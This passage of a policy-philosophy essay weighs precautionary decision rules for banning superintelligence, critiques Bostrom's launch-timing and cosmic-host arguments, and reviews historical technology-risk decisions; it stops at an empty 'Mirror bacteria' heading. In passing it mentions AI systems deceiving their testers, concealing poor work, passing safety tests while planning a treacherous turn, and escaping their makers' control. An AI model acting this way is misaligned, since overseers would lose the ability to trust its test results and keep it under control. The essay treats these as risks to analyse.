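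For maximin to support a ban, the ban must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it may not. If another country could secretly build the machine anyway, the worst realistic outcome under a ban is also extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban. Bostrom rejected maximin for a related reason. Because we can never eliminate existential risk completely, he said, the rule would have us all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Gardiner could dismiss Bostrom's example, a cosmic accident that began in a distant galaxy, as unrealistic, but a secret AI project is harder to dismiss.

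An advocate who does trust a probability can still give extra weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes disliking unknown probabilities from caring more about bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, and argues that the second attitude supports precaution better. A minister with that attitude could accept Carlsmith's 5% and still take stronger measures than expected value alone would justify, but would have to say how much extra weight the worst case deserves.

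Minimax regret, another cautious rule, can lead to the opposite choice from maximin. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5, and losing the lake counts as −12.

| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
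|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Minimax regret instead compares how far each choice could fall short of the best alternative. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so under this rule the right choice is to add it. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts the benefits that people give up by being careful. Someone who used it for superintelligence would have to compare the regret of causing an extinction with the regret of having banned a machine that would have been safe and cured most diseases. If the losses on one side are large enough, the answer is obvious, but people would have to agree on the values first.

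### Shue's conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue avoided maximin in his work on climate change. Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), argued that a society must take vigorous action, even without a precise probability, when three things are true:

- the possible losses are massive;
- the losses are likely enough to take seriously, because people understand the mechanism that would cause them and the conditions for it are accumulating;
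- preventing them would not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other uses for the money.

Requiring a mechanism rules out fantasies. It would be a disaster if all the oxygen on Earth burst into flames, but nobody knows of any way that could happen. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, calls the need for a mechanism his "anti-paranoia requirement". He also warns against assuming that a probability must be small just because it is unknown.

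Climate change met these conditions easily. The physicist John Tyndall had reported in 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs surprising amounts of radiation, and by 2010 scientists had been measuring the build-up of the gas for decades. The case of superintelligence is less complete. The conditions seem to be accumulating, because AI systems are becoming more capable and companies give them more to do without supervision. Researchers have also observed parts of the mechanism, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals and concealing poor work. But Tyndall's successors understood warming far better than anyone understands the rest of the path from a model that misbehaves in a test to a machine that permanently defeats everyone who tries to stop it.

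Shue doesn't say precisely how much of the path to catastrophe people must understand before they act. On a strict reading, superintelligence fails his test until someone can explain how a takeover would work. On a more lenient one, it's enough to know that people are building something that may outwit them and whose goals they can't reliably control. Anyone who takes the lenient reading should check that the burning oxygen doesn't pass the test too.

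Shue's own experience shows the danger of reading the test too strictly. In 2010 he thought that the most extreme possibilities, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, did not yet meet it. Four years later, researchers reported evidence that the collapse had already begun and could not be stopped, though Shue expected it to take two or three centuries. The ice may have been out of balance since before 1996. He concluded that the last opportunity to prevent a disaster can pass decades before anyone sees the disaster. Bostrom's treacherous turn raises the same worry about AI.

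Shue's three conditions are also meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so governments may still have reason to act even if superintelligence fails to meet them.

The cost condition does the most to distinguish one policy from another. Shue says that costs too high for preventing one extra hurricane a year might be reasonable for saving scores of cities from the sea. By that standard, governments can easily justify requiring companies to test whether they can contain a model, or to report when one escapes. A worldwide ban is harder to assess. It might do little more than delay some products, or it might deprive millions of people of a cure. If we say extinction is bad enough to justify any cost, the condition no longer rules out any policy, and Shue's principle differs from Manson's catastrophe principle only in describing the danger better.

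### Hansson's two tests

Gardiner and Shue both require some evidence that a danger is realistic. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) asks what to do with "mere possibility arguments", his term for arguments without such evidence. Someone making such an argument claims that an action *can* lead to a terrible or wonderful result, and concludes that we should therefore avoid or take the action.

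Such an argument is sometimes good enough. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously put it down, because he loses nothing by doing so. But it would be a mistake to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ just because they might prove poisonous years later, since they might also cure people.

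Anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. People tend to consider only the possibilities somebody has mentioned to them, or only the ones that suit their side. Hansson offers two tests to correct this.

Applying the test of alternative effects means checking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action. Critics of nanotechnology warned that armies could use flying robots the size of insects to attack people. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. Unless there is some reason to take the attacks more seriously, the warning isn't a reason to oppose the technology.

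The bare claim that superintelligence could destroy humanity fails this test, because superintelligence could also save humanity from something else. Supporters of a ban need evidence to make a stronger case. They could point to models that concealed their behaviour in experiments, and ask why protection from a plague should require a superintelligence when vaccines and less powerful AI might be enough. Supporters of building it would then need to name a threat that only a superintelligence could stop. At that point, neither side is arguing from mere possibilities, which is a large part of what Hansson wants the test to achieve.

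The test of alternative causes is whether the feared or hoped-for result depends on the action in question. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it might create a "nano divide" between those who had it and those who didn't. Hansson replied that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever governments funded instead. He also said that, although people hoped nanotechnology would provide cheap fresh water from the sea, biotechnology or something else might do it first.

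One way to test an argument for banning superintelligence is to apply it to other imagined dangers. If we should ban superintelligence because nobody can prove it won't kill us, we should also ban radio messages to distant stars, because nobody can prove that hostile aliens won't hear them. Most people who want to ban superintelligence would not go that far, and they can explain what makes it different. Companies are deliberately trying to build machines that pursue goals and outperform people at nearly everything, and existing models have already tried to deceive the people testing them. Unlike the lack of proof of safety, these reasons support a ban on superintelligence without also supporting a ban on radio messages.

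The test applies equally to promises. If a company says that governments should hurry because superintelligence could end poverty, it should explain why ending poverty requires superintelligence rather than better use of the technology and money we already have.

An argument that passes both tests deserves attention, but the tests can't establish how much anyone should give up to prevent the danger. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, includes them in a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that support different conclusions and ask scientists to refute or sharpen them. After the two tests, they judge how serious each remaining argument is by whether the technology is new, whether its effects would be unlimited in space or time, and whether it would interfere with complex systems. Superintelligence scores highly on all three criteria.

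The last step is to choose a policy that one could still defend in hindsight. A minister who required companies to prove that they could contain a model before training a stronger one could probably defend that decision in 2045, whether or not the danger had been real. A permanent ban is harder to judge this way, because if it worked, nobody would ever find out whether it had been necessary.

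## Two arguments by Nick Bostrom, worked through

Bostrom did as much as anyone to persuade people that superintelligence could end humanity, but two of his recent papers lean towards building it fairly soon. One is about how long people now alive can expect to live, and the other about what aliens, gods or the makers of a simulation might want from us.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) separates mundane considerations from arcane ones. Mundane considerations are secular ones that most educated people would recognise, such as illness and death. Arcane ones include aliens, theology, bargains between superintelligences and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks arcane considerations are important but leaves them out of this paper because they are harder to reason about.

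Bostrom's word "mundane" describes how familiar an idea is, not how much evidence there is for it. Nobody has seen a machine reverse ageing, and he counts this as mundane only because he assumes the technology first.

### Forty years or 1,400

Some people compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

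Bostrom counts only people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

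Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below 33.3%.

The general formula uses the annual chance of death before and after the launch, m₀ and m₁, and the quality of life before and after it, q₀ and q₁. With a constant chance of death m, people live for another 1/m years on average, so launching is better if

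x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life also became twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% depends on generous assumptions. One is that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. Another is that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. In his later models Bostrom often discounts future years by 3% annually, which would lower the limit to 44%.

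The benefit must also depend on superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that other medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the whole argument is about saving people from death.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, because it gives every life a positive value. Bostrom says the tolerable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence could be "plausibly as high as 100%", since such a machine might not kill everyone. But it might treat the survivors terribly, and that possibility could lower the tolerable probability. Another reader feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

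### How long to wait

A government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The expected remaining life of a person alive today is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and the years they would then gain. E(t) is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

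(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk falls to 18.6%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If research cuts the risk by half each year, the threshold is 3.4% and the wait is 3.9 years. But if research cuts it by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so under the model it is best to launch immediately even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

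A reader who programmed the model reported a small mistake in Bostrom's table of results. There does seem to be one. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

A bigger problem is that the model overstates how many people die during a delay. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now. With the lower rate, and safety research again cutting the risk by 10% a year, the launch threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The right threshold is somewhere in between, since the death rate among people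 now alive will rise as they age. The error does not affect the 97% limit, but it makes the model's recommended launch date too early.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone has a system capable enough to launch and a deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years after that, and 2% from then on.

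Suppose developing the system would normally take five years, during which the risk of it killing everyone would fall by 5% a year from 50%. If a decision-maker could speed up development without limit, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. Taking the full five years before the same pause would reduce the risk to about 20%, but in the model this reduction doesn't justify the extra delay. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he thinks the length of development may be hard to change in practice.

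The advice to pause late depends on that early burst of safety progress. If research went no faster once the system existed, a year's pause would do as much good before then as after. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst, but nobody has observed one, and his rates are illustrative. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds on Bostrom's timing models and points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

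Gan shows how much depends on this. In one scenario, a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and allows 30 months for development, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, the danger halves every 2.9 months, and the company needs about 17 months to make its final model safe enough. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months and would miss the deadline even if it did no work on the model's capabilities.

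Gan also includes a danger that Bostrom's timing models leave out. In those models, an AI can cause extinction only at launch, so developing it quickly, or going "swift to harbor", carries no such risk. Gan assumes that training a more powerful model is dangerous, because nobody yet knows its properties, and that operating existing models is also dangerous. A final pause would come too late to prevent a catastrophe during development. Bostrom considers that nearly capable systems might make the world more dangerous by helping people build weapons or start wars, but he treats this as a reason to keep the final pause short.

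Finally, he adds safety tests, so the launch date depends on the results rather than being fixed. In one scenario, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of its tests, but a system planning what Bostrom called a treacherous turn would pass far more often.

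### Adding the survival of humanity

None of these models gives any weight to the survival of humanity beyond the people now alive. To see how much this matters, suppose that people also value humanity's survival, and that this value is equivalent to v extra years of life for each living person. If humanity is sure to survive without superintelligence, launching now is better than never launching if

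(1 − x) × (1,400 + v) > 40 + v.

The table shows how the limit changes with v, and also gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Value of humanity's survival, in years per living person | Highest risk worth taking for a 1,400-year life | Highest risk worth taking for a 60-year life | Best delay, for a 1,400-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 33.3% | 9.4 years |
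| 40 | 94.4% | 20% | 9.6 years |
| 1,400 | 48.6% | 1.4% | 17 years |
| 14,000 | 8.8% | 0.1% | 39 years |

Giving humanity's future a little weight hardly changes the first result, because a 1,400-year life is such a large gain. The 97% therefore depends on assuming both that the gain is enormous and that humanity's survival matters little or not at all. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, valuing humanity's survival at even 40 years per person lowers the limit on acceptable risk from a third to a fifth.

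One reader asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this would extend the best delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom's 2013 estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would make v about 125 million years. The highest risk worth taking would then be about one in 90,000. But this still assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence. Suppose instead that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year until a superintelligence removes them, and that the risk from superintelligence again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years. If the other dangers had a 1% chance instead, the wait would be about 17 years. So caring about future generations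 is a strong reason for a longer delay, but it justifies a permanent ban only if superintelligence would stay more dangerous than everything it could protect us from.

Bostrom had planned to cover this perspective too. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted on the online forum LessWrong, he says he left it out to keep the paper from getting even longer and might never write it up.

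### Critics and replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made two main objections. The first was that Bostrom often states his conclusions without the condition they depend on. Habryka's example was Bostrom's statement that surgery, not Russian roulette, is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't add that the analogy is appropriate only if nothing matters except the welfare of people now alive.

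Bostrom asked how he could have stated the premise more prominently than in his title, which ends "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that considerations for existing people are not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about what happens after they die.

Habryka is right about the conclusions. Bostrom states the person-affecting premise clearly near the beginning, and near the end he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson without repeating the premise. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared in February likewise begins with the surgery analogy and mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. Bostrom is also inconsistent about how sure he is. On his website,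 he writes that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he writes only that it becomes "plausible".

Habryka's second objection was to the value premise. He thought it was as unsuitable for public decisions as the outlook of someone who would kill anyone standing between them and a longer life. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he said, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and we would probably not be here. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive lived happily.

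Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it might be one component of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can usefully examine one component at a time. He also said governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Habryka, who said he probably didn't value them equally either. Someone can care much less about future people than about their own family and still think extinction would be a disaster. A failed launch would kill everyone, including the kind of children and friends who usually outlive a patient who dies in surgery.

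Bostrom mostly uses his risk figure for the probability that everyone dies, but another critic started from footnote 21, which allows it to stand for the expected fraction of people who die instead. On that reading, the first model implies that we should build a superintelligence that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even a little about the future, it is better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children.

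Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk "acceptable". The first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models include other factors. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same.

The critic answered that the later models also imply accepting high risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch comes when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly help his case. A company that launches a machine it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress. And anyone who thinks it matters how people die, as well as how many, may also think nobody should expose others to such a risk without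 asking them.

Häggström makes this last point about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks might be too much. But he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks an ordinary person offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would reject even a 1% chance as absurd.

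Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but only for those now alive. He suggests that old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This calculation leaves out future generations, whom Häggström cares about.

On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's version of the operation, a social planner decides and the patient's wishes don't count. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that one can still analyse the options to inform their choice. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it makes consent more important, because superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion patients with different interests. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have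 less to lose and less time to wait. A majority could therefore impose a deadly risk on people who would rather wait, or a delay on people who will die because of it. A vote would make either decision more legitimate but would not remove the conflict.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a certain moral view. Bostrom's disclaimers show that he knows these claims are different, though someone who quotes only his slogan may not realize it.

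### The cosmic host

The other paper is about the arcane. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in the form of notes, Bostrom (2024) argues roughly as follows.

1. There is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos as a whole.
2. The host may care about places it does not directly control, perhaps including Earth.
3. There may be cosmic norms, which the host's members support.
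4. We would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms.
5. A superintelligence could discover the norms and act on them better than we can, so the host may want us to build one that will be a good "cosmic citizen".
6. Most delays make it more likely that nobody will ever build one.
7. So, other things being equal, the host seems to disfavour delays that make this much more likely.

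Bostrom gives several independent reasons for the first step. We might be living in a simulation, which would need a simulator. The universe might be infinite or extremely large, in which case it probably contains other advanced civilisations. There might be many universes, or a god. Even if no such being or civilisation exists now, people might one day create superintelligences that come to dominate the cosmos.

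He supports the fourth step partly with an analogy to everyday manners. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train and the other passengers want the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. He suggests that newcomers to the cosmos should be similarly humble.

Bostrom supports the sixth step by comparing two six-month pauses. In one, a company with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures. That pause probably can't last, because competitors will catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced models. He thinks this pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the enforcement agencies may grow while it lasts.

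His caveats are much stronger than in the other paper. He calls the effect of delay on whether anyone ever builds a superintelligence only "tentatively" important. He says it "seems very unclear" whether the host would like the character of an earlier superintelligence better or worse, and that the paper is "not an attempt to cover all possibly relevant factors". He adds that if a delay doesn't significantly increase the chance of permanent failure, the host may prefer that we solve the alignment problem first.

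In an appendix, Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such failures usually produced AIs with the same goal, the host might prefer that we fail to align our AIs too. So even if we knew that a host existed, we could not tell whether it wanted us to succeed.

### Climbing the ladder

A critic writing in 2026 described Bostrom's argument as an "assumption ladder" because each assumption depends on the ones before it. For the argument to work, the advanced beings must be rational in some sense we can recognise, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances. They must also have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

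The critic found problems at every level. Human reasoning may be a peculiar product of our evolution. Octopuses are intelligent too, but they have not developed technology such as radio telescopes. Messages between distant stars would take so long that civilisations could hardly negotiate or enforce an agreement. Some civilisations might hide, sleep for billions of years or have no interest in anyone else. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, the critic would call it domination rather than a norm. We might still be wise to obey, but we would lose one of Bostrom's moral reasons for doing so.

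The last step is the weakest, particularly when the question is how fast to build. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than we are at working out what the host wants. But people have to decide whether to delay before they have a superintelligence to ask, so they must rely on their own weaker judgment. Bostrom recognises part of this problem and notes that cosmic norms might apply to what we do now, but that doesn't tell us what the norms require. Even a superintelligence might not be able to find out by thought alone. The critic suggests that it might first have to search for signs of alien civilisations.

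The first step is much easier to defend than the later ones. Many people would accept that the cosmos probably contains something far more powerful than us. But they would have to know what it wanted before they could draw a conclusion about a six-month pause.

One LessWrong commenter accepted much of the cosmic host idea but drew the opposite conclusion about how quickly to build superintelligence. He compared launching a badly aligned superintelligence to bringing an antisocial child to a birthday party without first teaching it to behave. He thought that if we can't align AI with human values, we should at least make sure it can cooperate with its neighbours, however long that takes. He also doubted that a delay would lead to permanent failure, because he expected people to rebuild after a catastrophe and oppressive regimes to collapse eventually.

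Bostrom replied that speed may still matter, since the host may also care about the risk that we never contribute anything. He called his views on the subject quite tentative. The disagreement shows that the argument as it stands fails the symmetry tests, because the same cosmic premises can support hurrying or waiting. The choice between them depends on how likely a delay is to become permanent, which we can investigate without a theory of the cosmos.

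### Advice that needs no cosmic host

Bostrom prefers similar kinds of pause in both papers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its own lead for safety checks, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium and a worldwide prohibition, and he thinks the prohibition carries a particular risk of becoming permanent.

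In both papers, Bostrom prefers short, voluntary pauses largely because he expects government-backed pauses to outlast their purpose, so the papers' agreement should not count as two independent arguments. The paper on the cosmic host adds only that distant beings might object, which a government can't use because it doesn't know who they are or what they want.

The paper on timing is more useful. Anyone who proposes a long ban should address the tens of millions of people who die every year and whom a superintelligence might save. The paper also makes a good case for letting the launch date depend on safety tests, provided that the tests are hard to fool and the people in charge respond to the results. But it can't justify speeding up development, because it leaves out the value of humanity's survival, the consent of the people at risk and the chance of losing control before the launch.

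It also doesn't compare the side effects of haste and delay evenly. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, it might drive research underground or require oppressive enforcement. He mentions a couple of possible benefits of a pause, such as more money for safety research, but has no similar list of how speeding up could backfire. It might intensify an international race or leave governments less time to prepare. Many of the 14 dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Past moratoria on other technologies could at least show how often temporary restrictions become permanent and how often research moves elsewhere.

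## Earlier decisions based on untested arguments about technology

Scientists and officials have faced untested arguments about dangerous technology before. They exploded the first atomic bomb and switched on the Large Hadron Collider although some people feared that either might destroy the world. They paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, did nothing about self-replicating nanomachines, and have recently begun to restrict work on mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

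### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

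The project's physicists examined the danger. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test. It is unclear whether their colleagues had used exactly the same reasoning before the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that practically every collision caused a reaction. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large another cooling effect, named after Compton, would stop the reaction.

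"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air. But it left open a remote possibility that air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. This caution was sensible, because the Castle Bravo test showed eight years later that weapon designers could overlook an important reaction.

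The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945, and the worry that it would ignite the atmosphere had only taken up some physicists' time. James Conant, who watched the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1979, two American weapons scientists showed that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the sea. Igniting the oceans would require adding about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and then setting off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

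The physicists were right, but how they decided was less reassuring. Teller admitted in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because it relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists told civilian leaders about the risk. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who was not a nuclear specialist, complained that to an outsider any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

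### A moratorium that ended

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance would escape a laboratory and make people ill. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an experiment by John Morrow and colleagues increased these fears and attracted entrepreneurs.

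In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all of them complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

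About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had little data, and some prominent participants objected to the outcome, but the group decided to resume the work under strict rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed more containment, which could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a weakened bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including copying the genes for powerful toxins, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted their own.

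The rules loosened as evidence came in. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The institutes began easing the restrictions substantially in 1979, and within a few years patients were injecting human insulin made by bacteria.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. It was voluntary, so it only partly answers Bostrom's worry about government-backed pauses, but the official guidelines that followed also became weaker. It helped that the moratorium came with a plan for a meeting to decide what should replace it.

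### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they escaped and could feed on living things, they might multiply fast enough to reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up research on the most dangerous self-replicating technologies, which he thought included intelligent robots.

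Few people outside the field paid attention to grey goo until 2003, when remarks by Prince Charles led to "banner headlines" about it, according to a scientist writing in the magazine Physics World. The scientist was on a working group that the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had set up to study nanotechnology. Many participants in one of the study's workshops thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health in unpredictable ways. The final report, in 2004, found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating nanorobots in the foreseeable future and recommended precautions with nanoparticles instead.

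Drexler had changed his emphasis by then too. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he still thought runaway replicators were physically possible but no longer thought molecular manufacturing needed them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler explained that machines that cannot copy themselves would do the job more simply and efficiently, so nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. He complained that the scare had distracted people from more serious issues, such as strategic competition. Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology's other imagined futures.

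The workshop dismissed grey goo on the grounds that replicators are impossible, which would make everyone permanently safe. Drexler's reason was much less reassuring. He thought replicators were merely pointless, in which case a malicious person might still try to make one. Nobody has settled which view is right, because nobody has restricted or built replicators. The warning failed mainly because it described a terrible machine without showing how anyone could make it.

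### Black holes near Geneva

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes assurances that physicists gave the public about black holes in 1999 as "substantially mistaken". Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider could produce black holes under certain assumptions. CERN, the laboratory building the collider, concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation.

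Nobody had observed Hawking radiation. Ord and colleagues recount that physicists had even suggested testing the theory with black holes made in accelerators, and that critics asked why CERN was relying on it.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that the Large Hadron Collider would be safe even if black holes did not evaporate. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth and the stars should not have survived. This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano answered that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth anyway, and that some white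 dwarfs and neutron stars that still exist are dense enough to stop an uncharged one. They also found that in some scenarios a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to do any harm.

CERN's safety group relied on this work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Other physicists also argued that a disaster was impossible, including Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008). But *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the safety group went further than Giddings and Mangano by saying that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". One of CERN's committees then called the group's work "proof". Giddings and Mangano had answered only some of the arguments of another critic, the physicist Rainer Plaga.

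Opponents sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider and lost. It has run for most of the time since 2009, and nobody has detected a black hole there. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be here to report its destruction. Evidence from white dwarfs doesn't have this weakness, because astronomers could have noticed if cosmic-ray collisions were destroying those stars.

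### Mirror bacteria

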